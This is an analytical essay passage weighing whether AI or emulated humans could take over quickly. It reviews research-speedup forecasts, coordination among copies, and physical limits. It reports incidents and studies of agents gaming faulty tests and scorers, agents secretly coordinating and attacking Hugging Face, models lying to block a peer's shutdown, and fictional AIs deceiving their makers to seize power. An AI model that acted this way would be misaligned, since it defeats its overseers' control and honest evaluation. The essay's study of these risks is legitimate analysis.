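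A doubling of the pace is a large change, but not yet an explosion, because research can speed up once, when a new source of labour arrives, whatever the value of *a*. In an explosion each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, which could be hard to see at first. If *a* is 0.9, each doubling takes 8% longer than the one before, and if *a* is 1.1, each takes 6% less time. Nobody could tell these apart from one year of noisy benchmark scores, though only the second leads to an explosion.

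The doubling is more impressive as evidence of how much work AI is doing. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra, whose earlier forecast Karnofsky used in his argument from numbers, works at METR but took no part in the study. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI capability depends on both better software and more training computing. If computing grows as before, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
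2. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, the necessary speedup might be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra stresses that this is a speedup, not an increase in headcount, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. A fast emulation would have the same advantage, but here it would be spread across a company of people and machines.

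Cotra's second step depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, with the equal weights used above, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software research, and her argument needs it to go two to three times as fast. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, either experiments are not yet as tight a bottleneck as Whitfill and Wu's second model implies, or AI is getting more out of each experiment.

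### Choosing which experiments to run

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this last ability in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a second AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt as the standard.

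A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. On these tasks, AI is already cheaper than the people it would replace, which is Shulman's starting condition. Choosing better experiments also works like adding hardware, so it could ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

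Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring the computing used. That score has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration, even though newer models reach expert-level results much sooner. This second measure may matter more for an intelligence explosion, since AIs doing research would soon have to go well beyond anything human experts have done. The tasks also have quick feedback and results that are easy to check, and much research has neither.

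Models do worse at judging what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had already given confident judgements on every pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those judgements 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5, and the experts could be wrong, but the gap fits the pattern of Epoch's tests, in which models were weakest where nobody could check the answer automatically.

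### Forecasts for 2027

METR's report led several forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, had published new forecasts less than three months before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly a system that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

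Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of METR's increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They then extend recent trends in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
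| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The last date is the earliest because the full model includes the feedback from automation, but it is also the least reliable. Even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small, extreme part of the model's runs, and Lifland and colleagues don't know why the model went wrong. When they also require the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the predicted date moves later. The other methods are more robust, but they rely on many of the same figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

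Jaffe and Sherburn had already put their own result into the group's model. If the three-month doubling continues and applies to research inside the leading companies, the chance that better research judgement alone will sustain an explosion rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and both conditions are doubtful, since the trend covers less than a year.

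Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is among the few people to estimate the probability of takeover itself. Speaking as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk had become severe even over the next 6 to 12 months, and was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. The 10% allows for some slowing of development, and he puts the risk significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was influenced by METR's finding and by the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano wants companies to stop improving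 their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

Christiano's 10% estimate still means he thinks a takeover within a year is unlikely. The estimate is a personal judgement about several uncertain steps, and the research on software feedback mainly concerns the first, whether superintelligence arrives so soon.

Others have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He points out that when growth is exponential, small errors about the rate of acceleration lead to large errors about dates. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI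 better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Some of the doubt comes from people who use AI at work and don't see anything like a tenfold speedup. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses one such person, a reader named Jim who uses AI every day. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but largely agrees with Jim about present systems, and has argued for a year and a half that their poor ability to learn makes them less productive. Jim's experience and METR's finding can both be true, because AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments with measurable results. This is the work AI does best, so AI research may speed up long before most other jobs do.

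## Acting with a single purpose

The second premise of the argument for a quick takeover is that all of the system's thinking serves one purpose. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumed this, but a divided population would spend much of its thinking on disputes among its members.

Copies of one mind may not act with a single purpose, because their aims can conflict and they may be unwilling to die for an aim they share. If a miser copied himself, each of the two would want his own bank balance to grow, so they would describe their aim in the same words and still fight over the money. Two copies of a doctor who wants to end malaria do want the same thing, but each may refuse to let anyone delete her for its sake.

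A group attempting a takeover needs enough unity that its members divide the work and nobody informs on them. Their unity doesn't have to be perfect, since Cortés won with allies whose aims differed from his.

### Copies of one person as they grow apart

Suppose an emulated engineer copies herself. A day later, the two copies share all their memories except those of the past day, and they agree about politics and their work project. Their private interests already conflict, because there is only one husband and one house for the two of them. Deleting either copy would destroy only a day's memories, and some people would accept that. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites Hanson's comparison of this loss to forgetting a night of carousing.

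After a year the copies have different colleagues and different skills. They probably still want much the same things for the world, but deleting one of them would now erase a year of her own experience. After a decade they are more like sisters who had an identical childhood. One may have lost faith in the project, and neither is likely to see the other as a backup of herself. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen. In *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asks readers to suppose that a hundred exact copies of their whole community split off five years ago, and to consider whether they would want anything to do with the other communities.

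Growing apart matters most for secrecy. Suppose 10,000 people join a conspiracy, and each has one chance in 10,000 of going to the police. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Ten thousand new copies facing the same choice would nearly always decide alike, so their chance of keeping the secret is close to 99.99%. As the copies diverge, their decisions become more independent and the chance falls towards 37%. Their similarity can also prevent a plot, because if the original would have refused to join, every new copy will refuse too.

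Copies of an emulation diverge as they live through separate experiences, and faster copies diverge sooner in calendar time. At a speedup of 5, two copies each have a decade of separate experience after two calendar years. At a speedup of 100, this takes 37 days, and at 10,000, less than nine hours. Speed therefore helps emulations satisfy the first premise but makes the second harder to satisfy.

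### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's paper describes how emulations could avoid this drift and why competition might favour the ones that did. His first method, which Salamon also mentioned, is to save an emulation's state at peak productivity. For each short task, the project runs a copy from that state, then deletes it and gives the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy first learns the material, and the project saves a new state to copy from.

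The same method keeps the copies loyal. The project can test some of them exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting their software directly, and then trust others started from the same state. It deletes each copy before experience can change its loyalties.

All this depends on copies accepting deletion. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and a copy might provide it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who thinks deletion is death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier would. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future copies, and about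 all of them equally, has a reason to make them care about one another.

Competition then spreads the willingness to self-sacrifice. Owners keep adding emulations until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Suppose that cost is $10 a day and an ordinary emulation earns exactly $10. A self-sacrificing group that is 20% more productive earns $12 per member and can bid the price of hardware up to $12, so that each ordinary emulation loses $2 a day. A country could forbid such groups, but Shulman expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them could soon overtake the rest.

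Shulman's argument ends with a hypothetical war between two powers. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-concerned people would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but Shulman writes that a superorganism would find the loss no worse than its everyday deletions, because it can replace the dead as it builds new hardware. Growing back from 10% takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks if the population doubles every three weeks.

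### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that both evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. A brain is more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Keeping values the same across a large system is hard because its parts adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination.

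Hanson also thinks that short-lived copies of a single version would innovate less. An emulation who is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and what separate copies learn may be hard to merge. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes more cheaply. For example, before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson concludes that emulated organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but would not include a whole civilisation.

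In a later post, *Cooperate or Specialize*, he accepts that copies of one person have even stronger reasons to cooperate than family members do, and expects other emulations to be wary of them for that reason. Industrial societies weakened family clans so that people could change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, and he thinks firms and cities of emulations would also avoid relying on any one clan of copies.

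Both men expect many emulations to be deleted. In the future Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, doubts that they would accept this without resisting, since each would be a fully aware person.

Shulman's first step, copying an emulation as it was in its best hour, is convincing where the copies consent. Deleting copies before their aims drift should also work, but it makes long plans much harder to carry out. If each copy lives for a week, a plan that takes two subjective years needs about a hundred handovers, and each copy must rely on notes from its predecessor. Saving a new state after each stage of learning avoids this, but then every later copy inherits any change of heart. The copies would still agree with one another, as the second premise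 requires, but their shared aims might no longer be the original's.

Hanson's strongest point against a takeover is about specialists. A takeover would need experts in law, engineering, finance and war, and the saved states for those experts would come from copies who had spent years apart. Uniting the different specialities would therefore not be easy, even though copies within each one could easily act together.

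His point about contracts is good for an ordinary economy, where they might work nearly as well as devotion, so Shulman's argument from competition is doubtful. But the point is weak for a conspiracy, because people plotting against a government can't ask its courts to enforce their agreements. A quick takeover also doesn't require superorganisms to win in the market, since one project could deliberately build a single loyal group.

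The war is the least convincing step. A superorganism that loses 90% of its members probably also loses most of its factories and power stations, and any third power could then defeat it. Like superorganisms, self-concerned emulations with well-protected backups might not fear the retaliation much.

Shulman also concluded that superorganisms could keep the peace. Two governments that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors could search everywhere without carrying secrets home, because they could send only short, public messages and both governments would regularly return them to their saved states. He thought such arrangements might grow into a single world authority, which could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. So the same methods could help rivals stop a takeover or share power after one.

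### Copies of one AI model

Copies of an AI model usually run on the same fixed weights, which their work does not change. They differ only in their context, meaning their instructions and whatever they have read and written so far. They therefore don't grow apart over a decade as people would, but different instructions can put them in conflict from the start.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three instances of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts per model. Instances of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their conflicts, while most runs with two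 older models ended by force or never ended.

Other researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on a repeated version with identical instructions. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so models from different companies may make unreliable allies.

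Most models cooperate when told that the other player is similar enough to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single-round game. Eight defected essentially every time when they knew nothing about the other player. When given a score for how similar the other player was, six models switched from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but did not cooperate at all at 100%.

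A little arithmetic explains why a selfish player might switch. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. If *b* is the chance that both make the same choice, then

cooperating earns 3b,  defecting earns b + 5(1 − b)

and cooperating pays better once *b* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest of this kind and seldom to the common good. Copies can therefore cooperate without sharing aims if they expect to choose alike. But Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players. If each member of a group of 100 has a 99% chance of following another's lead, and they decide independently, the chance that all 99 others follow is only 37%.

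Merely telling a model that it is playing itself has less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models pay points into a shared pot over 20 rounds. When the instructions put collective welfare first, all four gave less if they were told they were playing themselves. Most of the differences shrank when the researchers reworded the instructions. A common opponent may increase cooperation more. In a tournament in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), Phi4 and Qwen3 cooperated especially well within their groups when the groups also competed with one another.

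Acting alike can even make it harder for agents to act together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system flooded it with 2.4 million job requests instead of taking turns, as a group with a common plan would have done, and the system accepted 117 of them.

### How cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents copy one another's misconduct. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

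In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

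Such agents share a bad habit but not a plan, since each one cheated to finish its own task and none needed the others to succeed. The habit also faded quickly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record, but the figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

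### The message board at OpenAI

Agents at OpenAI went much further in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skill. Each was meant to work in isolation, and many had tasks that were impossible to do honestly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

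These agents did have a shared plan. One of them coordinated much of the research and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed its assignments on. It had taken over the work of an earlier agent, so the plan could outlast any single agent.

Some agents sacrificed themselves in a limited sense, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help what they called the "collective". "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose because their tasks were impossible. Coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict.

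About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation did not require identical copies. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that OpenAI partly blames its training, which had taught agents to work as subordinates of other agents. If so, a company can unintentionally train agents to have something like a worker ant's obedience.

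Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that models would lie or tamper with settings to prevent the shutdown of another AI they had worked with, although nobody had asked them to. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, replaced the threatened AI with a human employee facing dismissal. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty to their own kind probably doesn't explain the behavior.

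Cotra, one of the three investigators, found the scale and the self-sacrifice alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks a similar group could hide inside an AI company, bring in each newer model, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. The main reason for doubt is that the agents wanted to pass a test, and Anderson notes that they kept to this unambitious goal throughout. He expects later groups to be more ambitious, because an agent with a large aim is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help, but he considers the evidence from this incident mixed.

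### Motives for a takeover

An emulation begins with a human's attachments and ambitions, which arguably makes it more dangerous than a de novo AI. It has lasting aims from the first day, and it can fear death, resent captivity and hold a grudge for subjective decades. Emma, the fictional emulation whose owners erase her memory and stage false escapes, would have good reason to want revenge. An AI, by contrast, may want nothing more once it has finished its task. Many people have also wanted to rule, and whoever pays for the first emulation might choose to be the person scanned. Shulman's method would give such a person an army and a police force whose members all agree with him, which no dictator has had. A project that seeks someone willing to die a million times for a cause could also easily select a fanatic.

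The same attachments also support the opposite case. An emulated woman remembers her children and friends, and most people, however ambitious, would not want to harm everyone they had ever loved. Her builders can also judge her character from decades of conduct before choosing her. An AI has no such history, and developers who reward its behaviour during training can't yet tell what aims result. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to attack another company. An AI could also seek power without loving it because, as Bostrom and others have argued, almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. If training does produce a dangerous aim, every copy of the AI has it.

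The experiments of 2026 don't fully support either case. The aims of current AI agents look narrow and depend heavily on the situation, which is reassuring if a takeover requires years of patient ambition. But Anderson points out that thousands of instances in the same situation can turn hostile at the same time without having had a hidden goal beforehand. Emulations of a carefully chosen person would probably be safer than an AI whose aims nobody can inspect. But emulations of someone who wanted to rule could be more dangerous, because they would have a motive from the start and could use Shulman's methods to stay united.

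## From planning to physical control

The third premise of the argument for a quick takeover is that the system can use its plans to gain physical control before its opponents can organise a response. Even a united population of fast, clever minds would need someone or something outside its computers to act for it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present AI systems cannot make humanity lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. More training might supply these skills, but access also depends on who owns those systems and what the owners allow.

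### Three stories of a takeover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides an AI takeover into four phases. In the first, human researchers do most of the work of building the AI. In the second, the AI becomes better at AI research than they are, improves itself and acquires the six superpowers. The third phase is covert preparation, in which the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, escapes any confinement and gathers resources. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom's most drastic version begins with a surprise strike, using weapons the AI has invented and hidden in advance. If the weapons can copy themselves, the AI needs only a tiny stock to start with. He also mentions less dramatic possibilities, such as taking over political processes or breaking into weapons that people have already built.

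Bostrom gives no timeline for the phases. The strike might last only days, but the AI has to do its inventing and testing during covert preparation, so the length of the takeover depends mostly on how long that work takes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, obtains money and computers, and recruits human helpers, but isn't yet clever enough to manage without people. It secretly releases a disease that kills many people and leaves the survivors short of workers and dependent on AI for treatment. Companies and governments then hand more of the economy to AI and robots. Sable later becomes able to design machinery that needs no human help, and the spread of that machinery kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one illustration and expect real events to go differently. The story would presumably take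 years, since robots could hardly replace much of the world's workforce in a few weeks.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), dates almost every step of its scenario. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company has an AI by September 2027 that does AI research better than any human. In October, a committee of executives and officials votes six to four to keep using the AI despite evidence that it is working against its makers, because a Chinese company is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims rather than the company's.

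Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. By the end of 2027 the most powerful people in Washington can consult it, and many do for hours every day. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and people build them, taking instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which one new AI will replace them both, and they secretly design it to serve their own aims. In mid-2030 the new AI kills nearly everybody, because people are in the way of its factories.

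In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the AIs take over well before the killing begins. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. People could probably still shut Agent-5 down then, which is why it doesn't attempt a coup. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs would win any fight. The AIs' control therefore becomes irreversible at some point in the two years after Agent-5 appears.

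The AIs in the story could perhaps have moved faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they are "not in a rush" and first make sure they could survive without people. The story's dates therefore depend partly on a guess about how patient such an AI would be.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also changed their forecasting model to include the time it takes to train a new model after each software improvement, which lowered their estimated probability of a very fast takeoff. Since then, METR's findings at Anthropic have led them to expect automated AI research sooner. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 30 months from December 2027 to mid-2030 would become 40, but all these revisions are about software, and progress in software is poor evidence about how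 quickly anyone can build factories.

### What emulated humans could do in each story

| Story | What somebody has to invent | Where it needs factories or people | What fast emulated humans could manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four phases | In the drastic version, weapons for the strike | People may unknowingly help to make the first ones | Hiding, earning and recruiting, but probably not the weapons |
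| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | A disease, then machinery that runs without people | Human helpers at first, robots later | The early steps, but probably not the final machinery |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Better robots, factories and weapons | Existing industry and a large workforce, with government approval | Lobbying and management, but the engineering much more slowly |

The political steps need the least intelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A firm of emulated lobbyists could meet that standard on its first day. Officials might trust the firm less than an AI adviser, however, because they would know that each lobbyist had been a person with her own interests, whereas the AI would reach them as a product that had passed its tests.

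Agent-5's copies think at about 200 times human speed, so they fit a century of thinking into the first half of 2028. Emulations running at five times human speed, roughly the limit on present hardware, would fit in two and a half years. That would be plenty of time to supervise builders, who work at ordinary speed whoever directs them, but far too little for the engineering, because the scenario's factory designs are generations ahead of anything in use.

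### Waiting for experiments

A plan that depends on an invention has to wait until somebody finds out whether the invention works. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that many stories of a quick catastrophe fail for this reason. Luuk, who does research at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, breaks such a story into a chain of six links:

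1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either knows enough already or lacks some vital knowledge.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it gets it quickly.
4. It quickly turns knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. With the knowledge and the control, it is able to cause one.
6. It quickly does so.

"Quickly" here means within a couple of weeks. Any of the links could fail, but Luuk focuses on the third and fourth. He accepts that an agent might complete them in days if everything it needs is digital, or if a sufficiently dangerous system already exists and only a weak check on authority protects it. If the agent needs a new physical technology, he expects the third link to take months or years.

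Luuk draws on the history of science to argue that a superintelligence would start with everything people know now and have to learn the rest by experiment, as they do. Archimedes was probably as able as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of later mathematics and measurement. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even excellent reasoning needs confirming. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012.

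Physicists took decades to confirm that the Higgs boson exists, but an AI might act on a well-supported guess instead of waiting for near certainty. How much certainty it needs before attempting a takeover depends on the consequences of failure. An AI that can fail unnoticed may try again, but one whose first attempt would alert every government has a strong reason to test its equipment beforehand.

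### How much a better choice of experiment helps

Luuk turns the argument into a small model. A researcher has a pool of ideas to test, and a fraction *r* of them would work. With probability β, which represents intelligence, she picks the best idea available. Otherwise she picks one at random, which works with probability *r*. Her chance of choosing a productive test is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

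If all tests take equally long, the cleverer of two researchers finds productive ideas faster by the factor

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Suppose that β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and that one idea in twenty works. Then

π(0.9) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905
π(0.1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145
M = 0.905 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2

If half the ideas work, M is only 1.7, because a random choice is often good enough. As *r* approaches zero, M rises towards its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

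Luuk then simulated agents searching for 100 possible discoveries. Most settings also included 900 useless ideas. An agent could test some of the discoveries only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent was. In two of the six settings, ten of the discoveries also required a long wait for permission. Luuk ran agents at each of five intelligence levels 100 times in each setting and measured how long they took to achieve every gain available to them. The table gives the average times for three of the levels.

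| Setting | Regular (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Regular ÷ superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, 75% useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with permissions | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
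| Physical, with permissions | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Superintelligence makes little difference when most ideas are good. It makes a large difference when most are bad, but mainly because the regular agent takes longer, while the superintelligent agent takes about as long in both cases. In the physical world, a problem hard enough to need a superintelligence is also likely to need slow experiments.

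The limit on M comes from the numbers Luuk chose for the agents. Since β cannot exceed 1, setting it at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher means that nothing could be more than ten times as fast. Somebody who thinks human scientists pick the best experiment one time in a thousand would get a limit of 1,000. Luuk also simulated an agent with a β of 0.0009, and the superintelligent one was up to 82 times as fast as that agent. The two sides disagree about how far a superintelligence would surpass human researchers, which the model takes as an input. The closest measurement is Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers only the use of computing in AI research.

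The gap between 902 and 9.4 also follows largely from the assumption that test time is fixed. A perfect chooser needs about nine tests in either setting, and at 100 units each, nine tests take 900. Luuk calls this assumption the model's strongest structural commitment, and acknowledges that a superintelligence might find a faster substitute for an experiment or test several ideas at once. He replies that the new method would itself need slow testing, which is true, but the agent would have to do that testing only once. If validating a method took two tests and made later ones ten times as fast, validation and the nine tests together would take 290 units instead of 900.

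The simulated agents also do one test at a time. With a thousand laboratories, agents choosing at random could try nearly every idea in one round, and would wait only for discoveries that depend on earlier ones. This would help emulated humans most, since they can supply many competent experimenters but no better judgement. Luuk replies that extra laboratories cannot shorten a single long test or a chain of dependent ones, and that anyone who can run a thousand laboratories already has a good deal of control. The second point is strong if the system is in hiding, but not if governments give it laboratories, as they do with Agent-5.

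The model also assumes that all the agents end up with about the same discoveries. This favours the ordinary researcher because it excludes any idea that only a superintelligence could have had.

The model's units can stand for any length of time. If one physical experiment takes a month, the regular agent needs about seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months. Luuk counts ten months as slow because he is arguing against takeovers that last days or weeks, but most people would find it frighteningly quick. His argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI could invent and use a decisive physical technology within two weeks, but much less reason to doubt that it could within a year or two.

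The effect of waiting for permission can also be interpreted in two ways. In the digital setting, the waits cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that they slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. But they delay the superintelligent agent by 41 time units and the regular agent by 56, and the superintelligent agent still finishes in about a third of the regular agent's time. The same formalities would also delay defenders, unless defenders could waive them in an emergency.

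### Supply chains, freight and secrecy

Even a tested design has to be built, which requires materials. The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh thinks that people who predict extinction neglect this part. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that they spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. His main example is *AI 2027*.

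Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that the forecasters treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack. He thinks they assume that a superintelligence could reproduce global supply chains overnight, although hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. They also assume that it could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without anyone noticing. One can be sure that the stronger player will win at chess without knowing how, but Kaveh thinks this confidence is misplaced when winning requires moving heavy objects.

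His point about freight is a strong argument against any scenario in which an AI goes from a few rented servers to an industry of its own in weeks. A mine or a chip factory takes years to build, and most of that time goes on construction, deliveries and adjustment rather than thinking, so the waiting limit applies here too, with a large waiting fraction.

The supply-chain objection has less force against *AI 2027*, where the AI doesn't have to reproduce the supply chains because their owners put them at its disposal. Governments waive the rules in the special zones, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and displaced workers move there for high wages. Moving freight still takes time, and the scenario allows two years for it. An AI in this position resembles a new chief executive, who can direct the company's warehouse workers without first building the warehouses. *AI 2027* has to defend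 the assumption that governments would allow this and continue to allow it.

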